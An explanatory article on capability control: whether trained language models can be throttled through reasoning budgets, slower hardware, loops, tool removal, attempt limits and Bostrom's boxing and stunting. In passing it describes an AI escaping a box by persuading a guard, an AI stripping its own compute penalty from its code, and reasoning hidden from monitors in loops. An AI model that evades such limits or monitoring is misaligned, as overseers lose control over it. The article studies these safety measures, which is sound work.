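# Can a trained AI model be made less capable without retraining it from scratch?

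## What does it mean to limit an AI by making it less capable?

Capability control is the branch of AI safety that tries to prevent harm by limiting what an AI system is able to do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed it under that name in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) and contrasted it with motivation selection, which tries to shape the goals a system pursues. One form of capability control is to make a system less capable when it may be too capable to be safe. This is fairly complicated for a modern AI model, because nobody wrote its abilities as settings that an engineer could lower.

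Throttling an AI means deliberately lowering what an already trained model can do, either by limiting how its operator runs it or by changing its weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. Recent debates and proposals have made the question of limiting AI less hypothetical, although they concern what to build or release next. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources to report that many employees of the two companies no longer believe it is safe to release their strongest internal models. Her sources described a debate over whether to keep future models for internal use, and over whether to train new ones at all. A few days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The company's chief scientist,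 Jakub Pachocki, had already proposed "common limits" on training, which developers would promise not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached some concrete milestone (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

### Boxing and stunting

Bostrom's main capability control methods are boxing, incentives, stunting and tripwires. Boxing restricts what a system can reach. John Danaher's summary of Bostrom's chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies describes physical boxes, such as a container surrounded by a Faraday cage to block radio signals, and informational ones, which at the extreme let the system answer only yes or no over a teletype. Incentive methods arrange the system's surroundings so that it benefits from cooperating. Tripwires are detectors and tests that lead to a shutdown if, for example, the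 system's skills improve suspiciously fast. Stunting limits the system's faculties by running it on slow hardware, cutting its memory or narrowing the data it can process.

Throttling is stunting applied to a finished neural network. Boxing leaves a system's abilities intact, so a boxed system that persuades a guard to release it escapes with all of them. A stunted system would be less capable after escaping, provided the limitation goes with it. Slow hardware doesn't meet that condition, because the system leaves it behind. Danaher points out that the distinction blurs when the limit is on information, since withholding data from a system both contains and handicaps it.

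Bostrom thought that stunting an AI too much would leave it as unintelligent as ordinary software, while stunting it too little would leave it able to overcome its limits. He also thought that restricting its data was unreliable. A system only allowed to study peptide chemistry could still infer a good deal about the rest of the world, because a dataset that looks narrow to people may have implications they have missed.

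A neural network can be throttled uniformly, which makes it weaker at everything, or selectively, which removes one ability and keeps the rest. Most people would prefer selective throttling if they could have it. Both options came up in *Superintelligence 13*, a session of an online reading group on the book. The organiser asked whether an AI would be easier or harder to stunt because it will have many capabilities, each at its own level. One participant compared this to the human brain, where a tranquilliser dependably slows down the whole brain, while a stroke destroys some parts and spares others, with consequences that range from slight to total. Another participant wanted a monitoring system to keep blacklisted subjects, from explosives to programming languages, out of the AI's inputs and memory.

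### The early proposals

The plainest statement of the turn-it-down idea is a 2015 post on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-running interest in AI risk, under the title *Summoning the Least Powerful Genie*. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, had been devising elaborate restrictions on how much a superintelligent AI could alter the world. The post's author wondered why anyone should make the thing superintelligent in the first place. People control the computer it runs on, after all, and can give it slower processors, less memory or a smaller neural network. The author then raised the obvious counterargument, that nobody knows how much computing power is enough, or where "above human level" ends and danger begins. (Whether anyone can find a safe level at all is still an open problem.)

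One way around this is to start with very little computing power and run copies of the AI with more and more of it until one solves the problem. The author preferred to add a penalty on computation to the AI's own goal. If the task is to plan the collection of 10,080 paperclips, an AI that maximises its chance of success has a reason to grab every processor it can, since any increase in that chance counts as an improvement. Under the revised goal, the AI looks for any plan $p$ with at least a 90% chance of success and minimises $T(p)$, the time spent reaching that plan, subject to $P(\text{success} \mid p) \geq 0.9$. Extra intelligence is then useful only if it saves time overall.

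Commenters doubted that plans are safer because they are quick to find, since a system might find dangerous plans faster than harmless ones. The author replied that a less powerful mind could at least have produced the same plans, but conceded that the AI might submit as its "plan" a copy of its own source code with the penalty removed. The scheme is also difficult to use today because it assumes an explicit goal to which a programmer can add a penalty. Developers can reward a language model for brevity during training, but the finished model contains no explicit goal that they can edit.

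In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) proposed numerical limits, based on human abilities, for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can handle the broad range of intellectual tasks that people can. They estimated the brain's storage capacity at no more than about $10^{15}$ bits and recommended giving an AGI far less. Ten million bits might be enough, based on an old estimate by Alan Turing. They considered anything above ten gigabytes unsafe, because the machine could then store roughly the whole text of English Wikipedia. Its working memory would hold two or three pointers to items in long-term storage. Artificial delays would slow its perception, and it would take longer to make more uncertain decisions. It could not rewrite its own code. They also suggested building in human biases, such as the planning fallacy, so that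 the machine would be bad at planning a takeover.

The storage limit shows why such caps are unreliable. A network of seven billion weights, which is small by present standards, takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and so exceeds the limit. Rounding each weight to 4 bits shrinks the same network to 3.5 gigabytes, which is within the limit. The file size does not show how much weaker the rounding has made the network.

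Trazzi and Yampolskiy anticipated much of this. They wrote that capping the number of operations per second is insufficient because the brain's methods may not be efficient, and a better-organised machine could do more with the same number. They also acknowledged that such a heavily constrained system might not achieve general intelligence at all, which is one horn of Bostrom's dilemma. Two years later, *Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2020) added that AI researchers lacked the standardised data on human limits that they would need.

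Speed and memory were not the only targets. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted to limit what a system knows. MDL stands for minimum description length, roughly the size of the most compact specification of a system. Drexler assumed that developers already have an AI which can improve other AI systems and whose workings they cannot read. They set it to rewrite itself, but they change the measure of improvement from "smarter" to "smaller", on condition that the result still passes a range of tests of its ability to learn:

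Improve(initial-AI, initial-AI, metric(tasks, min-MDL)) → MDL-distilled-AI

Vocabulary, history and the facts of chemistry take up a lot of room, and a good learner can pick them up later, so the pressure towards compactness should remove them. It should also remove any plans about the outside world, since a plan that refers to particular things needs information about them. The developers then teach separate copies only what each one's specialty requires. They can also restart a copy from a saved state for each task, so that it retains nothing from earlier tasks.

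Drexler was frank about the weak points. It may be extraordinarily hard to judge how much a system can infer from what its makers teach it, and a set of harmless specialists, connected together, could amount to something dangerous. His scheme also needs an AI of great power before it can start. (The word "distillation" has since settled on a plainer meaning: training one model, usually a smaller one, to imitate the outputs of another.)

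### Where a neural network keeps its abilities

What these proposals say about processors and memory fits a program that searches for answers and does worse when it has less computing time. Many chess programs work this way. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, does not, or at least not so simply.

A language model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic steps that combine input numbers with stored numbers called weights, or parameters. A large model has many billions of weights. It reads and writes text as tokens, each about a word or part of a word. One run of the network from input to output is called a forward pass, and it produces the next token. To write a paragraph, the model runs repeated passes, each taking all the text so far as input. Running a trained model in this way is called inference. Engineers count the computation in FLOPs, which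 are single arithmetic operations on real numbers. The number of FLOPs in a pass depends on the network and the length of the text, and hardly at all on how hard the question is.

Nobody types the weights in. Developers start from more or less random values and let an algorithm adjust them. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, the network predicts the next token over and over across a vast body of text, and the algorithm nudges the weights in whatever direction would have made the predictions better. The usual score is the loss,

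$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the network gave to the token $x_i$ which actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction. Then come the fine-tuning stages, also called post-training: further training on worked examples, on people's preferences between answers, and by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and the algorithm reinforces what earns a reward. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, as well as to be helpful and honest assistants. Pretraining loss does not depend on that stage. A cap on this loss alone, without the other measurements that Pachocki wants alongside it, would therefore miss whatever the later training adds.

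In an essay that Fortune (2026) reported on, Pachocki described modern AI as something that people grow more than they design. This makes throttling awkward, because a model's knowledge of chemistry, its grammar and its skill at planning are all stored in the same billions of unlabelled numbers, and no single number represents intelligence. Drexler noted that machine learning separates knowledge from the capacity to learn, since a short specification of a network plus gigabytes of data produces a system full of "opaque, numerical content". But that separation holds before training, and afterwards a developer has to work with the opaque content. Slower processors, the first item on the 2015 list, delay a model's answers without making them worse. On a chip ten times slower, the network takes ten times as long to produce the same token, which may give human overseers time to react.

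### Three kinds of throttling and four tests

A developer whose trained model seems too capable has three options. The mildest is to limit how the model runs without changing its weights, for example by capping its reasoning budget, the number of tokens it may write while working through a problem before it answers. A more invasive option is to change the weights by deleting some of them (pruning), storing them with fewer bits (quantization), or training the model further to remove specific knowledge or skills (unlearning). The developer can also withhold the model and train a weaker replacement, perhaps by distillation. The 2015 post did not distinguish these options. Slower processors and less memory limit how a model runs, but turning an existing model into "a smaller neural network" means either cutting parts out of it or training another one.

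Two tests help in judging any such measure. The first is whether it lowers the best performance anyone can get from the model, which matters more for safety than average performance. A model may do worse in ordinary use but still do as well as ever for someone who prompts it carefully, gives it better tools or fine-tunes it a little. This effort is called elicitation. The second test is whether the model is still useful, since a model that can no longer do its job is hardly better than no model.

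Limits also differ in who, if anyone, can reverse them. An operator can remove a cap on tokens by changing a setting. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the cap, and so can any user of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download and alter. Changes to the weights themselves remain in every copy, but they may be easy to undo. Researchers check this with a recovery test, in which they briefly retrain the weakened model and measure how much of the lost ability returns. A developer may still want a limit that it alone can reverse, so that it can restore the ability once better safety methods exist.

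The last test is how much computing time and engineering work the limit takes, and how far it puts the AI at a competitive disadvantage. The organiser of the *Superintelligence 13* discussion worried that an unconstrained AI would overtake one under capability control as soon as somebody else was less careful. He or she compared such methods to slowing down AI research, which helps in the short term while people look for better solutions.

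## Why is a trained model's computation fixed by the length of its input and output?

Almost all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network in which every token goes through every layer. The amount of arithmetic therefore depends on how much text goes in and comes out, and slower processors only delay the answer.

### One forward pass

A forward pass starts by looking up a list of numbers, called a vector, for each token. In a large model, each vector may hold 8,192 numbers. Each layer then changes every vector in two steps. In the attention step, the network multiplies the vector by stored weights to produce a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far, uses the matches to compute a weighted average of their values, and adds the result to the vector. Only this step moves information between tokens. In the feed-forward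 step, the network multiplies the vector by two large blocks of weights, with a simple non-linear operation in between. After the last layer, one more multiplication turns the final token's vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the software uses these probabilities to pick the next token.

A trained model does the same number of multiplications for a child's sum as for an open problem in number theory if the inputs and outputs are the same length. The numbers it multiplies differ, but no step checks whether the answer is already good enough.

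Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimated the FLOPs for each token as

$$C_{\text{forward}} \approx 2N + 2\,n_{\text{layer}}\,n_{\text{ctx}}\,d_{\text{model}},$$

where $N$ is the number of weights (leaving out the lookup table), $n_{\text{layer}}$ the number of layers, $n_{\text{ctx}}$ the number of tokens in the text and $d_{\text{model}}$ the length of the vector, or width. The first term has a factor of 2 because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The second term is the cost of comparing tokens with each other, so it grows with the text.

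A dense model uses all of its weights for every token, so one with 70 billion weights needs $2 \times 70$ billion, or $1.4 \times 10^{11}$, FLOPs per token. Processing a 1,000-token prompt and generating a 500-token answer therefore takes about $1{,}500 \times 1.4 \times 10^{11} = 2.1 \times 10^{14}$ FLOPs, regardless of the prompt's content.

This leaves out attention, which is reasonable for a text this short. In a network of the usual proportions $N \approx 12\,n_{\text{layer}}\,d_{\text{model}}^2$, so the second term is $n_{\text{ctx}}/(12\,d_{\text{model}})$ times the first. Chinchilla, the 70-billion-weight model in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), has 80 layers and a width of 8,192. At that width attention adds between 1% and 2% to the cost of 1,500 tokens, and only catches up with the first term at about 98,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. *Training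 Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* itself counts attention at twice this rate, which brings the crossover down to 49,000. (The lower rate fits the average token, which has only half of the text before it.)

The formula also omits the final multiplication over the vocabulary. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) found that ignoring this step understates total computation by roughly 10% for larger models and roughly 90% for the smallest. The computation for this step also depends only on the number of tokens.

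### What slow or cheap hardware changes

On hardware that sustains $10^{15}$ FLOPs per second, the arithmetic in the example takes about a fifth of a second, and at $10^{12}$, it takes three and a half minutes. The model computes the same probabilities for its answer at both speeds, apart from tiny differences in how chips round numbers.

Restricting memory works no better. Seventy billion weights at 16 bits each take up 140 gigabytes. If the chip's fast memory is smaller than that, the software has to fetch weights from slower storage on every pass, which takes much longer but gives the same result, or else the model doesn't run at all. There is no amount of memory at which the same weights run but produce somewhat less intelligent text. (Quantization could make them fit, but that changes the model.)

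Slowing a model down is still a safeguard when the danger depends on speed. A model that could break into a computer network in four minutes at full speed would need almost three days if it ran a thousand times slower, and somebody might notice in that time. The operator would also have to limit the number of copies, since a thousand slow copies do as much work in a day as one fast one. But slowness does little about an answer that is dangerous in itself, such as working instructions for a nerve agent, which are just as useful a few days later.

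Conversely, operators can make a model much cheaper or faster to run without changing what it writes. The most important example is caching, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, since these don't change when a new token arrives. Without this cache, the software would have to process the whole text again for each of the 500 output tokens, which comes to about 625,000 token computations instead of 1,500. Batching runs many users' requests through the network together, without mixing them, so that the chip reads each weight from memory once for all of them.

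In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. In the exact version, the software accepts a drafted token with probability $\min(1, p/q)$, where $p$ is the large model's probability for that token and $q$ is the small model's. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens to which the small model gave a lower probability than the large model did. This procedure reproduces the large model's probabilities exactly, so a poor draft model slows generation without reducing the quality of the output.

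For a mixture-of-experts model, $N$ in the formula counts only the weights that a token uses. Each layer of such a model has many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router chooses a fixed number of them for each token, depending on the text. The open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for example, has 35 billion weights but uses about 3 billion per token, so each token takes roughly $6 \times 10^9$ FLOPs.

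### Written reasoning adds computation

These factors fix the computation for each token, but the number of tokens depends on how much the model writes. If the 70-billion-weight model writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning before its answer, the first term alone comes to about $7 \times 10^{15}$ FLOPs, more than thirty times the earlier total. A model trained to reason in writing usually writes more on harder problems, so its total computation varies with difficulty.

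Using more computation at runtime is fairly new for neural networks. In a late 2021 dialogue between two AI risk researchers, Richard Ngo remarked that it was "pretty difficult to throw more compute at neural networks at runtime". Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that designs that have trouble using more computation are likely to be replaced by better ones for that reason. His prediction has since held up with reasoning models, although they are built on much the same transformer.

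Writing down intermediate results lets a model carry out longer calculations. Within a pass, a result from layer 40 can only reach higher layers, at the same token or later ones, so a calculation in which each step depends on the previous one can run out of layers. If the model writes down an intermediate result, the new token enters the next pass at the bottom layer and the calculation can continue.

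Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds. Chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Earlier work had shown that one pass can only solve problems in TC⁰, the class of problems solvable by circuits of constant depth, which may get wider for a longer input but not deeper. Merrill and Sabharwal then asked what happens as the number of written steps grows with the length of the input, $n$.

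| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰. It cannot simulate every finite-state machine, or always tell whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way links |
| About $\log n$ | Slightly more at best. The route problem remains out of reach |
| Proportional to $n$ | Everything that a finite-state machine can do |
| Polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

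The impossibility results depend on standard conjectures in complexity theory. The positive results come from a construction in which $t$ written steps simulate $t$ steps of a Turing machine, the usual abstract model of a computer. They assume slightly idealised transformers, and they show that suitable weights exist but not that training will find them. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a recent summary, reports that essentially all known results still place transformers without written reasoning inside TC⁰.

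Theorems of this kind are easy to overinterpret because they concern inputs that grow without limit. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) concluded that one formal bound on how many functions a model can apply in sequence restricts the model only on texts of astronomical length. A real network can do quite a lot with the particular number of layers it has.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives upper bounds on the serial depth of Google's Gemma 3 models, meaning the longest series of dependent operations they can do between one written token and the next. The bound is 4,490 operations for the model with 1 billion weights and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. The larger model has 27 times as many weights, but its bound is only 2.6 times as high. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20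 operations to that bound. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) uses a related measure and finds that depth mostly depends on the number of layers and has grown slowly over recent years. By definition, ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change this measure, because it alters the weights without adding layers.

### What models can do without writing

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, tested the theory on a problem designed to be serial. The model reads a series of rotations, drawn from a set of 60, and must name the single rotation they combine to make. Small transformers that wrote down the running result after every rotation were always right, for up to 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced these running results with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, compared with 1.7% for guessing. Models that recorded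 only every second result, or fewer, also did no better than guessing.

Models trained to answer with no written steps could follow about 8 rotations with two layers, about 30 with four and about 110 with eight. The number of rotations they can follow is therefore limited, but the limit rises quickly as layers are added, at least for a task the network has been specifically trained on.

On ordinary mathematics, models lose much of their accuracy without written reasoning, but not all of it. He et al. let four open-weight reasoning models, with between 1.5 and 32 billion weights, write out their reasoning on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. They then replaced the reasoning with filler and forced an immediate answer. Accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13% and 33%. On the harder AIME 2024 competition, the largest model lost 82 points. The largest model solved the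 most MATH-500 problems without its reasoning, but the drop in accuracy was about the same across sizes, so larger models did not depend less on writing.

These figures describe particular models rather than a law, because nobody knows the best possible single-pass score on MATH-500. The models were also trained to reason at length, and might have done better if trained to answer directly. He and colleagues acknowledge that in earlier experiments, meaningless filler tokens recovered some of the benefit of reasoning. They attribute this to the extra tokens making the computation wider, which helps when a problem splits into parts that the network can work on in parallel.

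The results are similar on a much simpler task. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) asked models for a person's year of birth when the text said only that the person was born in the same year as someone else, whose year the models also had to look up. Every model was at least 99% accurate when the year was stated directly. When the models had to go through the second person without writing out any steps, only the transformers with 8 billion weights reached about 50%, and most models were close to guessing. The result may not hold for larger models with more training, as the paper says.

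Limiting a model's written reasoning is therefore a far better way to throttle it than limiting its hardware. A smaller reasoning budget removes computation that the model was using. The network can still do whatever it could in a single pass, and no setting on an ordinary transformer reduces that.

### Networks built with a dial

Some networks are designed with such a setting. *Toward Runtime-Throttleable Neural Networks* (Hostetler, 2019) describes image-recognition networks that take a second input besides the image. They compute $h(x, u)$ instead of the usual $h(x)$, where $x$ is the image and $u$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much computation the network does. The purpose was to save power on phones and battery-powered sensors. A surveillance camera, for instance, could use more computation when the light is poor.

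The dial works by switching off blocks of the network. If a layer has 16 blocks and $u = 0.5$, then 8 of them run. Hostetler got the best results by always switching blocks off in the same order, so that the blocks in use at a low setting are also in use at every higher one. Training happens in two phases. In the first, the network sees each image at a random value of $u$ and learns to cope with missing blocks. In the second, the main weights stay fixed while a small controller learns which blocks to use. (A fixed rule can take the controller's place.)

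This reduced accuracy only slightly at full power, and accuracy then declined smoothly over a wide range of settings. Training only at $u = 1$ is ordinary training, and Hostetler found that the choice of training settings involves a trade-off between the best accuracy at full power and good accuracy across the whole dial. Liu, Parajuli and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamically Throttleable Neural Networks (TNN)*, extended the method to video and matched the peak accuracy of ordinary networks. Turning the dial down cut delay by up to 74% and energy use by up to 52%. They noted that a network without this training loses accuracy catastrophically as more of it is switched off.

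Other designs vary the amount of computation with the input. In adaptive computation time, the network repeats or continues its processing until a learned signal tells it to stop. An early-exit network has extra outputs at intermediate layers and answers from the first one whose confidence passes a threshold. An operator can reduce the computation in either design by making it easier for the network to stop. This mostly hurts performance on hard inputs, since the network would have stopped early on easy ones anyway. Mixture-of-depths models vary computation by token, using a router that sends only a set share of the tokens through a layer's computation while the others skip it. The halting signals, exits and routers all have to be trained, so an operator can't add them to a finished model without further training.

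The most developed way to adjust how much computation a trained language model does is to loop some of its layers. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion weights that runs one block of layers repeatedly on its own output. The operator chooses the number of repetitions. With the same weights, Huginn is equivalent to a network 36 layers deep at eight loops and 260 layers deep at 64 loops. Several later papers have measured the effects of changing the number of loops.

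*Looped Transformers* (2026) reports Huginn's scores on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense on which guessing gives 25%. *Late Entry in Looped Language Models* (2026) and *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* did not let the model write out its steps. *One Model to Loop Them All* (2026) introduced a newer model, Koi-4B, and estimated its score on a broad index of AI ability.

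| Model and test | Number of loops | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Huginn, HellaSwag | 8, 16, 32 | 58.5%, 64.7%, 65.2% |
| Huginn, GSM8K with written steps | 8, 16, 32, 64 | 26.7%, 38.2%, 39.1%, 39.7% |
| Huginn, GSM8K without written steps | 4, 32 | 3.1%, 4.9% |
| Koi-4B, general index | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 18, 26, 28, 29 |

Reducing the number of loops has very little effect over most of the range. Going from 64 loops to 16 cuts three quarters of the looped computation and lowers Huginn's GSM8K score by one and a half points. Nearly all of the loss comes at the lowest settings, so an operator who wants a noticeably weaker model has to remove most of the loops. There is also a limit to how weak the model can get this way, since Koi-4B with one loop is still about as good as Qwen3.5-4B, an ordinary model of the same size.

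The loops also don't replace written steps, at least in Huginn. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* reports that the model scored between 25% and 38% on GSM8K with written steps, depending on the scoring, and far lower without them, however many loops it ran. In Koi-4B, loops do replace some of the writing, so its answers are about 50% longer at one loop than at four. An operator trying to weaken such a model would have to limit the writing as well as the loops.

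Researchers can convert an ordinary model to run with an adjustable number of loops after pretraining. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) distinguishes these converted models from models like Huginn, which were pretrained with loops. The conversion requires substantial further training. *Learning from Recurrence* (2026) continued the pretraining of an ordinary model with a random number of loops at each training step, so that the shared layers learned to work at many depths. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) tested small Llama and OLMo models converted to run at one, two, four or eight loops. It also tested Ouro, a looped model with a trained exit gate. The operator can set the gate's stopping threshold and let the number of loops vary from token to token.

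As a safety measure, limiting any of these settings has the same weakness as capping tokens, since anyone with a copy of the weights can raise the limit again. Loops also add computation that nobody can read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers may want to avoid recurrent designs for this reason, since an ordinary transformer has to write out long reasoning in words that a monitor can check.

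## How far can an operator weaken a model by limiting how it is run?

An operator can make a model write less before it answers, give it fewer attempts, take away its tools, or send some of its requests to a weaker model. These limits don't change the model's weights, so the operator can impose or lift them immediately. Their effects range from almost none to completely preventing some kinds of work.

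### Less reasoning

The most direct way to limit reasoning is to interrupt it. In 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues tried this on s1, a model with 32 billion weights that they fine-tuned on 1,000 worked problems. When the model reached its token limit, the software inserted the marker that ends the reasoning, and the model had to answer using the reasoning it had completed. To get longer reasoning, the software suppressed the marker and added the word "Wait". The researchers called both methods budget forcing. Lengthening the reasoning raised s1's score on the AIME 2024 competition from 50% to 57%.

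Commercial models now come with effort settings, which make a model reason for longer or shorter without fixing the number of tokens. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs the same index, a broad set of tests, at each setting. In the table below, the results for OpenAI's September 2026 model come from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, and those for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 come from a report by Artificial Analysis (2026). Artificial Analysis used different versions of the index for the two models, so scores can be compared only between settings of the same model.

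| Model and effort setting | Output tokens for the whole index | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 10.3 million | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 18.2 million | 52 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 25.6 million | 55 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 32.3 million | 55 |
| GPT-6 Astra, max | 54.3 million | 57 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, low | 13.1 million | 58 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, max | 143.7 million | 66 |

Going from max to medium effort removes two thirds of Astra's tokens and lowers its score by five points. Going from medium to low removes fewer than half of the remaining tokens but lowers the score by another nine points. Huginn's loops showed the same pattern. Fable 5.1 loses only eight points when it writes 91% less.

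Models remain fairly strong even at the lowest effort setting. At low effort, Astra scores 44, about the same as the median model in its price range. Fable 5.1 at low effort scores within three points of Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at max effort.

Lowering a model's reasoning effort hardly affects its performance on some tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 scored 99.8% at medium, high and extra-high effort, and 98.3% at low effort, on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, a six-problem proof competition for high school students. Only one of 240 attempts lost marks from more than one judge. It was a low-effort attempt at the last problem, in which the model proved a special case and declined to claim a full solution. Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model, scored 69.3% under similar settings. Extra reasoning adds little when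 a task is well within a model's ability, as these problems apparently are for Mythos 5.

Low effort also leaves room for a lot of reasoning. Mythos 5 wrote about 42,000 tokens per olympiad attempt at that setting, against 100,000 at extra high. Removing the reasoning altogether does much more damage, as He and colleagues found with smaller models. But an operator can't impose a comparable limit on a model that writes programs or reports, because the work itself consists of writing. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Non-reasoning)* gives Astra a score of 45 with its reasoning switched off, using 12 million tokens. If that score comes from the same version of the index as the others, Astra is no weaker with its reasoning off than at low effort. The model presumably does some of its working out in its answers and over the many steps of a longer task.

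Training a reasoning model teaches it to give better answers at the same length and to make good use of much longer reasoning. In one early comparison, the reasoning model wrote about 30 times as much as the model it came from, and this extra length accounted for most of the improvement. An operator can remove that part of the gain by capping tokens, but the improvement at equal length remains because reinforcement learning has changed the model's weights.

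Early reasoning models typically needed about 100 times as much computation to solve 80% of competition mathematics problems as to solve 20%. Current effort settings vary computation much less, by a factor of about five for Astra and eleven for Fable 5.1, which is one reason lowering the setting weakens these models so little.

The same token limit can also affect models differently. In Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the two models got the same score at max effort, but Astra used 27,000 output tokens per task and Fable 5.1 used 78,000. OpenAI says in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model can solve problems with fewer written steps than GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes its reasoning harder to monitor. A cap that weakens one generation of models may therefore have little effect on the next.

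### Fewer attempts, no tools and shorter texts

An operator could also limit how many attempts a model gets at each task. OpenAI tested this on SRE-Bench, where a model has to work out what a compiled program does without seeing its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%.

Limiting the attempts therefore cost each model between 11 and 13 points. This is less than one might expect for Sol. If every attempt at every task had the same independent chance of success $p$, then the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be

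$$1 - (1 - p)^k,$$

which is 96% for $p = 0.559$ and $k = 4$. Sol's much lower result means that it mostly kept failing at the tasks it had failed at first. A limit on attempts only matters for tasks that a model sometimes solves and sometimes doesn't. Astra with one attempt also did far better than Sol with four, so this limit doesn't come close to undoing the progress between the two models.

Limiting the length of an attempt can matter more. Sol was tested on 20 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It took control in 5.5% of cases when it had 300 turns, each a round of acting and reading the result, and in 11.5% with fewer limits and otherwise similar settings. On another test of the same kind, OpenAI found that removing a six-hour time limit made little difference, because both models were fast enough to finish within it. The effect of these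 limits depends heavily on the task, and an operator who sets one without knowing how long the dangerous task takes may not weaken the model at all.

Tools are programs that a model can call, such as a search engine or a calculator. Anthropic tested two of its models with and without them, and also compared one agent working alone with several working together. (An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools as it goes.)

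| Test and restriction | Mythos 5, restricted and unrestricted | Opus 4.8, restricted and unrestricted |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert-level questions: no tools | 59.0%, 64.5% | 49.8%, 57.9% |
| CharXiv, questions about scientific charts: no tools | 88.9%, 93.5% | 80.5%, 89.9% |
| BrowseComp, facts that are hard to find online: one agent only | 88.0%, 93.3% | 84.3%, 88.5% |

Mythos 5, the stronger model, depends less on its tools than Opus 4.8 does. It loses about five points without them, while Opus 4.8 loses eight or nine, and on the expert questions Mythos 5 without tools does slightly better than Opus 4.8 with them. However, these tests only measure how well a model answers questions. A model without tools can't run a program, send a message or log in to a server, even if it knows how. Removing tools is therefore closer to boxing than to stunting, because it limits what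 a model can do on its own much more than it reduces what the model knows.

Limiting a model's context, the amount of text it can take in at once, rules out tasks that need more text than the limit allows and leaves shorter ones unaffected. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on GraphWalks, in which the model traces routes through a network of links that fills its context. Mythos 5 scored 79.4% on the largest version of one task, but outside users can't repeat the test because the problems exceed the million tokens that the public service accepts. A smaller limit would rule out more tasks of this kind. However, long projects don't always need a long context. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, Astra keeps notes from one context to the next and can search earlier contexts.

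Researchers tried to put such gains on a common scale in 2023. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques that improve a model after its initial training, including tools, better prompts and scaffolding, which is software that organises a model's work into steps or divides it between copies. For each one they estimated the compute-equivalent gain,

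$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C},$$

where $C$ is the computation that went into training the model and $C'$ is the amount that would have produced the same improvement without the technique. Toolformer, for example, was a model with 6.7 billion weights that could use a calculator and a search engine. It beat GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights and about 20 times as much training computation, on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge. Its tools were therefore worth a factor of more than 20 on those tests.

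Epoch AI's summary of the same title estimated that the typical gain was equivalent to using 5 to 30 times as much computation in training. Prompting a model to reason step by step improved results on many tests as much as using more than 9 times the training computation would, but took about ten times as much computation to run. Having a second model choose the best of 100 solutions was equivalent to more than 26 times the training computation on a mathematics test, and took 200 times as much computation to run.

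An operator who withheld everything today would set a model back by less than the tenfold or more in training computation that these figures imply. Davidson and colleagues relied on other people's results and had little confidence in any single estimate, and each estimate applied only to particular tests. Several of the techniques involved fine-tuning, which an operator can't switch off, and developers have since trained step-by-step reasoning into the models themselves. The 2026 comparisons above are in percentage points, which don't convert directly into training computation, but losing five to nine points without tools doesn't look dramatic.

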